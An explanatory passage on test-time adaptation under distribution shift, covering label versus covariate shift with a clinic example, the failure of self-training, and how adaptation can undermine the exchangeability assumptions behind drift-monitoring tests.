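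Some systems adapt during use without waiting for labels. This is fast, but it relies on the same kind of assumption as estimating accuracy without labels. In the clinic where the finding became more common, a system built to correct for label shift would estimate that half the patients now had the disease. It would raise the predicted risk from 69% to 90% for patients with the finding, and from 3% to 10% for those without it. If the real cause was covariate shift, the old predictions were exactly right and the adaptation made them wrong. A system that trains on its own confident predictions can also get worse, because it treats its confident mistakes as correct labels.

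Adaptation can also interfere with monitoring. Many tests assume that, without a shift, the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting systems that adapt while monitoring themselves. Successive forecasting errors are often related, so the scores may not be exchangeable even without adaptation, and adaptation can strengthen the dependence. The guaranteed limit on false alarms may then no longer hold. This doesn't show that adaptation makes forecasts less accurate, but people can't rely on such a monitor to judge whether it has helped. They would need to compare the adapted model with the original on newly labelled cases that neither has learned from.
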